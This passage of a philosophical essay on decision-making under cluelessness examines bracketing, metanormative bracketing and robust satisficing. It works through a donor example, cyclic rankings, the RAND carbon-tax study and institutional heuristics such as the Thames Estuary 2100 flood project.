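Sometimes different maximal sets support different choices. Clifton gives the example of eating fewer animal products. This spares farmed animals, but it may also leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If we are clueless about the combined effect on both groups, one maximal set can support the change and another can count against it, in which case bracketing permits either choice.

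The same thing could happen to the donor. Suppose her gift leads the people she helps to eat more meat, which harms farmed animals by 5 to 30 units. The animals form a set that favours not giving, and the near-term beneficiaries form one that favours giving. The total effect on both sets ranges from −20 to +5, so we cannot combine them, and she may either give or keep her money. If the harm were definitely 30, we could combine them, and she would have to keep her money because the total would be −20. So even if she uses bracketing, she still has to look beyond the intended beneficiaries and investigate side effects that she has some hope of estimating.

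Dividing the consequences differently can also change the verdict. People are the obvious locations of value, because their welfare is what matters. But the donation affects which people will exist. Each option, giving or not giving, is better for the happy people who will exist only if she chooses it. We can build a maximal set around either group, and the two sets conflict.

Using regions of space and time avoids this problem. A region of Earth in the far future might contain a happy person whichever act the donor chooses, and she has no idea which act makes that more likely, so she sets the region aside. Clifton thinks that regions are much more likely to give guidance, but admits that they do not seem to matter morally. This is a serious weakness, because the donor gets the intuitive answer only by dividing the world into such regions.

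Judging locations in groups also matters. Kollin and colleagues consider a "bottom-up" version of bracketing, which assesses each location separately and drops those about which we are clueless. They reject it because it can favour an act that is certain to do less good. In their example (with names added here), act A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an unknown event. Act B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara gets nothing under A. B always produces 20 units in total, and A always produces 11. But we cannot tell which act is better for Ben or which is better for Cara, so the bottom-up version ignores them both and chooses A. The four-step version counts everyone together and chooses B.

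### Cyclic rankings

Bracketing can also rank acts in a circle. In this case from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Act | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Person 1 gets 2, person 2 gets 2 | Person 1 gets 2, person 2 gets 10 |
| B | Person 1 gets 1, person 2 gets 20 | Person 1 gets 1, person 2 gets 2 |
| C | Person 1 gets 0, person 2 gets 10 | Person 1 gets 0, person 2 gets 20 |

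Between A and B, we are clueless about person 2 and about the total, so we consider only person 1, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C produces a higher total than A whether or not the event happens, so C beats A.

If "better than" cannot be cyclic, bracketing cannot be a theory of which act is better, but Kollin and colleagues are willing to treat it as a theory of which act to choose. For choices among three or more acts, they suggest a rule that excludes an act only if some rival beats both that act and everything that act beats. In this case, the rule permits all three acts.

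Someone with a cyclic ranking might also accept a series of trades that leaves her with a slightly worse version of what she started with. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first exclude any plan that total expected value would give her reason to abandon partway through, then apply bracketing to the remaining plans. This blocks the losing trades but sometimes requires her to act against the bracketing ranking. For example, if she starts with A and can trade it for other options, she must end up with B, even though bracketing ranks a slightly worsened A above B. Kollin and colleagues are also unsure how bracketing should handle gathering evidence that would change which effects she sets aside. This gap matters for a donor who could fund research before choosing a charity.

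### Bracketing moral views

Because bracketing over people leaves so many choices open, it may not even condemn obviously cruel acts. For example, kicking a puppy might outrage an onlooker, who then works harder to prevent human extinction. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) responds by bracketing normative views instead of consequences. By a normative view, he means a combination of a moral theory, standards for forming beliefs and a decision theory.

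A common way to handle uncertainty about such views is to average how strongly each one favours an act, weighted by our confidence in that view. A single clueless view can leave it unclear whether the average is positive or negative. Suppose the donor assigns a weight of 0.9 to maximising total value, on which the advantage of giving ranges from −190 to +210. She assigns the remaining 0.1 to a common-sense duty to help, which favours giving by 10 on the same scale. The average then ranges from −170 to +190. Metanormative bracketing sets the clueless view aside and leaves only the duty, so she should give.

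DiGiovanni also thinks this approach plausibly favours near-term causes. He gives two reasons to doubt that longtermist views would dominate the average because they imply much higher stakes: we cannot simply put their figures on the same scale as those of other views, and he finds the reasons behind precise long-run estimates weak.

In August 2026, Ameenah challenged this argument in *Metanormative Bracketing Needs a Rule for How We Slice Up Views*, an entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. Ameenah argues that the case for near-term causes fails once we add a rule for dividing up normative views. DiGiovanni had already acknowledged that no way of dividing them is obviously correct, and had left the extent of the problem to future work.

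How the views are divided can change what the donor should do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a duty to help favours giving by 2 after weighting. The donor also has some sympathy for a view on which she should do good but care more about her own family. Her family's interests count against giving by 5, and the effects on everyone else could be anything from −10 to +10. If this is one view, its total ranges from −15 to +5, so she sets it aside and gives. If concern for her family is a separate view, she is clueless only about the impartial part and sets only that aside. The duty and the family's interests then add up to −3, so she should keep her money.

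The division hardly matters in the puppy case, because no plausible view with a definite verdict favours kicking the puppy. The choice between near-term and long-term causes is much less secure, because some plausible views with definite verdicts favour near-term causes and others favour long-term ones.

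## Robust satisficing: choosing what is good enough on most estimates

Bracketing gives the donor an answer by leaving out the effects she is clueless about. Robust satisficing keeps those effects and favours the option that is good enough on the widest range of estimates, even if it is not the best on any of them. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as an alternative to maximising expected value when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad asked whether it is a sound rule for long-term policy.

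### Deep uncertainty and the carbon tax

The rule is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not support a single probability distribution over outcomes. In the milder form, people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. In the worst form, they recognize their ignorance but cannot even list plausible futures.

Around 2000, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed a method for such cases called Robust Decision Making. Analysts run a computer model many times and test each policy on all the simulated futures, whereas traditional scenario planners write two or three stories about the future and discuss them.

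Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study of climate policy. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technologies, and both together. The analysis went as follows:

1. They built a model in which many producers choose an energy technology and decide how much energy to use. Producers differ in how they trade cost against performance, and they learn about new technologies from earlier users. Wider use can also make a technology cheaper.
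2. They limited the uncertain parameters to plausible ranges, requiring the model to reproduce current emissions, the current mix of energy technologies and the historical speed at which new ones spread.
3. Far too many combinations remained, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that could stand in for the rest.
4. They varied the five parameters that mattered most to the decision and fixed the others at their average values.
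5. In each scenario, they scored every policy by its regret, which is the gap between its result and that of the best policy in that scenario.

The method ends with a search of the full range of parameters for counterexamples, which may suggest new policies to test.

The tax and subsidies together did better than the tax alone when producers had varied preferences and either wider use made new technologies much cheaper or producers could learn a lot from earlier users. In both cases early buyers help later ones, which is a reason to subsidise early buyers. When these benefits were small, the tax alone was the most efficient policy. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which subsidies alone were a viable response to climate change.

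Much as Tarsney did with r, they worked out how likely a policymaker would have to think the favourable conditions were in order to prefer the combined policy, so they did not need to estimate that likelihood themselves. The threshold was a probability of about one third (odds of about 1 to 2), which is useful to a government that cannot agree on a forecast. The donor in our example has less to work with, because no historical record could narrow her range for q as past emissions narrowed theirs.

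### Rules that one or two functions control

RAND's analysts usually count simulated futures, but the method also works with probability functions. Mogensen and Thorstad state the rule as follows:

score of option o = μ(Sₒ)

Here Sₒ is the set of probability functions in the representor on which o has a satisfactory expected value, and μ measures its share of the representor. An option is permissible if no other option scores higher. Martin Starr's domain criterion, an older rule that inspired RAND's researchers, scores each option by the share of functions on which it is *best*. If we give equal weight to every q from 0.4 to 0.6, giving is best on 52.5% of the representor and not giving on 47.5%, so the donor should give according to the domain criterion.

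The usual rules for imprecise credences do not count shares at all:

- **Liberal** permits an act if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. (This is not the rule that Greaves calls liberal.)
- **Maximal** is the maximality rule.
- **MaxMinEU** ranks acts by their lowest expected value.
- **HurwiczEU** ranks acts by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values.

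Mogensen and Thorstad object that these rules let one or two functions determine the verdict, regardless of the others. Under Liberal and Maximal, a single function can make an act permissible even if the act looks terrible on all the others. MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU ignore everything between the extremes. Suppose two tax policies do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail completely, but only the first does well if markets fail moderately. The first policy seems better, yet HurwiczEU ranks the two equally, and would rank the second higher if that policy did slightly better at the extremes.

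Several essays from August 2026 made similar complaints about maximality. Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize in the EA Forum competition, describes a group of beings who face a lifetime of torture. You can do nothing or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits you to do nothing, but it would require you to act if a trivial piece of evidence removed that nanosecond from the range. In the donation example, the donor must give if the range for q starts at 0.496, but need not if it starts at 0.494. Defenders of imprecise credences admit that the ends of such ranges are vague, so it is strange that such small changes in them can determine whether you are required to act.

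Vinding proposes that one act can be better than another to some degree. For an act that might be better or worse than doing nothing, his simplest measure is

D = (lowest expected value + highest expected value) / (highest − lowest).

For the donor, D = (−190 + 210)/400 = 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding 20 to the near-term benefit raises D to 0.15, whereas the same improvement made no difference under maximality. However, Vinding accepts that a value near 0 may be too vague to favour either act, and 0.05 is very near 0.

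He suggests comparing any two acts by the midpoints of their ranges, unless one act is better on every function. HurwiczEU uses the same midpoint when it gives the two extremes equal weight, so this proposal also ignores everything between them. *A note against the maximality rule*, another August 2026 essay, makes that complaint about maximality, under which someone who reports a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 ends up using only 0.45 and 0.65. The complaint is fair, but a midpoint rule does not avoid it.

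In the results that Aldred and Tremlett published, Mogensen called the worries about outliers and small updates important. But he noted that maximality is supposed to answer the yes-or-no question of whether to prefer A to B, and he was unsure what a graded answer would mean. Clifton thought the boundaries of our representors are so fuzzy that even the degrees would be unclear.

### Whether shares bring back a single probability

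Counting the share of probability functions that favour an option avoids relying on the extremes, but it requires a way to measure the size of a set of these functions. In the comments on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, one reader denied that any such measure exists. On this view, a function belongs to the representor because the evidence does not rule it out, and its membership does not determine its weight relative to the others. The objection is at least as serious for robust satisficing, which depends entirely on shares.

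The obvious measure is a second-order probability, the probability that each function is the right one. Mogensen and Thorstad use an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage to explain why this would defeat the purpose. Suppose exactly one credence is correct given your evidence, and you have a probability for each candidate. If you knew the correct credence, you would adopt it. So your own credence should be the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. If the donor gives equal weight to every q from 0.4 to 0.6, the average is 0.5. Giving is then worth 10, and she is back to maximising expected value with the single estimate she had rejected as arbitrary.

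Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the argument assumes the functions are rival hypotheses, one of which is true. But many philosophers who accept imprecise credences, such as James Joyce, think that vague evidence calls for a vague state of belief. On this view, the correct response to the evidence is the whole set, not any single member. A measure on the set assigns sizes to its parts, but these sizes are not probabilities of being correct, so there is nothing to average.

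They doubt that this is enough, for two reasons. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities *unknown*, which suggests that a correct probability function exists. Most of their analyses also count possible futures instead of probability functions. Exactly one of those futures will happen, so giving them equal weight looks very much like giving them equal probability.

Even if the reply works, we still have to choose a measure, and more than one seems neutral. We could give equal weight to each value of q. We could also describe the same beliefs by the odds against a good long-run effect, (1 − q)/q, which run from 0.67 to 1.5, and give equal weight to each value of those odds. On that second measure, donating is best on only 42.4% of the representor, so by the domain criterion the donor should keep her money. Greaves noted the same problem for indifference between possibilities.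 Here it arises for the probability functions in the representor, and it remains even if we call μ a measure of size instead of a probability.

### Why good enough instead of best

If we do have a measure, why count the functions on which an option is satisfactory rather than those on which it is best? The domain criterion, which does the latter, already values robustness.

Mogensen and Thorstad can treat a top score under robust satisficing as necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient, and use other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among options that tie. They therefore don't need the philosopher Michael Slote's more controversial view that you may choose a good-enough option even when a better one is just as easy to choose. The usual defence of satisficing, from the economist Herbert Simon, is that examining options one at a time and taking the first good-enough one saves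 the effort of finding the best. That defence doesn't apply to robust satisficing, because the rule compares options that have already been identified.

Their own defence treats each probability function as a voter. The domain criterion works like plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters back every option they find acceptable.

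Plurality voting can split votes between similar options. If 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone, and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot also includes a second combined policy with a more generous subsidy, and the 60% divide evenly between the two versions, each gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%, although nobody likes it more than before. Under approval voting, most supporters of one combined policy would presumably approve of the other too, so adding the second version would not help the tax.

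Vote-splitting matters even more when probability functions take the place of voters. Anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like, and the choice between policies should not depend on how many versions they make.

### Regret or a fixed threshold

Approval voting avoids the problem only if adding an option cannot change which other options are acceptable. This is why Mogensen and Thorstad reject regret, the measure that RAND's researchers normally use. Regret compares an option with the best one available, so adding a new option can make an existing one unacceptable.

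The donation example shows that robust satisficing can have a strange result, in which a donor should keep her money because a second charity is available. Suppose an act is satisfactory if its regret is at most 150. When the only options are giving to one charity and not giving, giving is satisfactory on 90% of the representor and not giving on 85%, so the donor should give. Now add the second charity from the coin-toss example, whose long-run effect is the opposite of the first's. Giving to either charity now has more regret when the other does well, and is satisfactory on only 68.75% of the representor. Not giving is satisfactory on 70%, so the donor should now keep her money.

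RAND's researchers like to measure regret because policymakers do not want their choices to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against such reversals matters much more. They also point out that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have had low regret despite the catastrophe. They therefore recommend a fixed threshold that does not depend on the other options.

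A fixed threshold creates a different problem for the donor. These are the shares of the representor on which each act is satisfactory, with equal weight on every q:

| Lowest satisfactory expected value | Giving | Not giving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 100% | 100% | Either |
| −100 | 77.5% | 100% | Do not give |
| 0 | 52.5% | 100% | Do not give |
| 5 | 51.25% | 0% | Give |
| 100 | 27.5% | 0% | Give |
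| 250 | 0% | 0% | Either |

Whether the donor should give depends on the threshold she uses. She should keep her money if she only wants to avoid doing harm, but give it if she wants to do even a little good. Her evidence doesn't determine which threshold to use. A regret threshold is more stable in this example because, with two options, it favours giving at every level below 210.

The rule also ignores how far an option falls short of the threshold. In the lopsided case from the discussion of bracketing, q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.501, and giving is worse than not giving on 97% of that range. But if the threshold is 5, giving meets it on just under 2% of the range and not giving never meets it. The rule therefore requires the donor to give, the same unwelcome result that bracketing had.

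Under robust satisficing, it also makes no difference how far an option exceeds the threshold. Take Thornley's choice between saving one life for sure and two opposite bets on saving 100 lives, and suppose any probability from 0 to 1 is admissible, with equal weight on each. If saving one life is good enough, the sure life passes on every probability function and each bet passes on only 99% of them. If these are the only options, the rule therefore selects the sure life, which Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose. If you can also toss a coin to choose between the bets, the coin toss ties with the sure life at 100%, and you can then exclude the sure life because the coin toss is better on every function.

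It is also hard to decide what the threshold should apply to. Clifton objects to Vinding's midpoint rule because adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding replies that this may be reasonable if we care about the range of total value, since the same background can change that range differently for each option. Robust satisficing with a fixed threshold also allows such reversals, and they are harder to defend. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a stranger will receive a benefit of 5 whatever the donor does. Not giving then passes on every function and giving passes on 52.5%, so this unrelated benefit changes the recommendation from giving to not giving.

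A threshold on total value makes most sense where there is a real line to stay above, such as human survival, because the threshold is then much less arbitrary. An ordinary charitable donation has no such line, but the cases Mogensen and Thorstad have in mind do. In those cases, a policymaker could reasonably prefer the policy that avoids catastrophe on the most estimates, although she would still need a way to measure "most".

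Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing cautiously. They think the strongest obstacle is that other voting methods might be better than both plurality and approval voting. Some of these methods do not need a threshold, and if one of them is the best model for combining probability functions, the case for satisficing fails.

### A method for institutions

Some of these objections matter less if robust satisficing is a practical method instead of a standard that determines which choice is right. Mogensen and Thorstad leave both readings open, but they think the method's appeal must rest mainly on intuitions about choice, because nobody has observed how it performs over the long run. Thorstad later defended the practical reading in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, which argues that Robust Decision Making and related methods are heuristics for institutions that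 face deep uncertainty.

One of his examples is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which set out to improve London's flood defences for the next century. Rising seas could flood the city if the walls were too low, but building them too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional methods with ideas from research on deep uncertainty.

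Thorstad finds that these methods have four features typical of heuristics. They ignore some of the available information, draw only some of the conclusions that the rest supports, combine the search for options with the choice between them, and give detailed advice on how to model the problem. The insensitivity described above is an example of the second feature, because a method that records only whether a result is satisfactory treats a slight failure and a disaster alike. This is a serious fault in a standard of right choice, but it may be a tolerable shortcut in a practical method.

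These heuristics require experts, computer models and long consultations, unlike the quick rules that suit someone lying in bed. They therefore make sense for organisations that can afford them and have a great deal at stake. A foundation could use them to compare grants, but they would cost an ordinary donor far more than her gift.

Thorstad uses this reading to answer two objections. The first is that institutions should just maximise expected utility. He replies that even if this is the right standard for actions, calculating expected utilities may be a poor way to meet it. Under deep uncertainty, a detailed enough model would be enormously expensive, and many reputable consultants would refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. The second objection is that the methods only restate old decision rules. For example, critics say that info-gap decision theory, which measures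 how wrong a best guess could be before the result stops being satisfactory, is really a worst-case rule. Thorstad answers that most of what is new is in the earlier stages, such as building the model, finding options and deciding when to stop.

The reply to the first objection works better for flood walls than for the far future. Engineers can check their choices against tides and floods and revise their plans as the sea rises. For long-run effects, these methods have no track record, and neither do simpler heuristics. The practical reading also does not supply the threshold or the measure that the donor needs.
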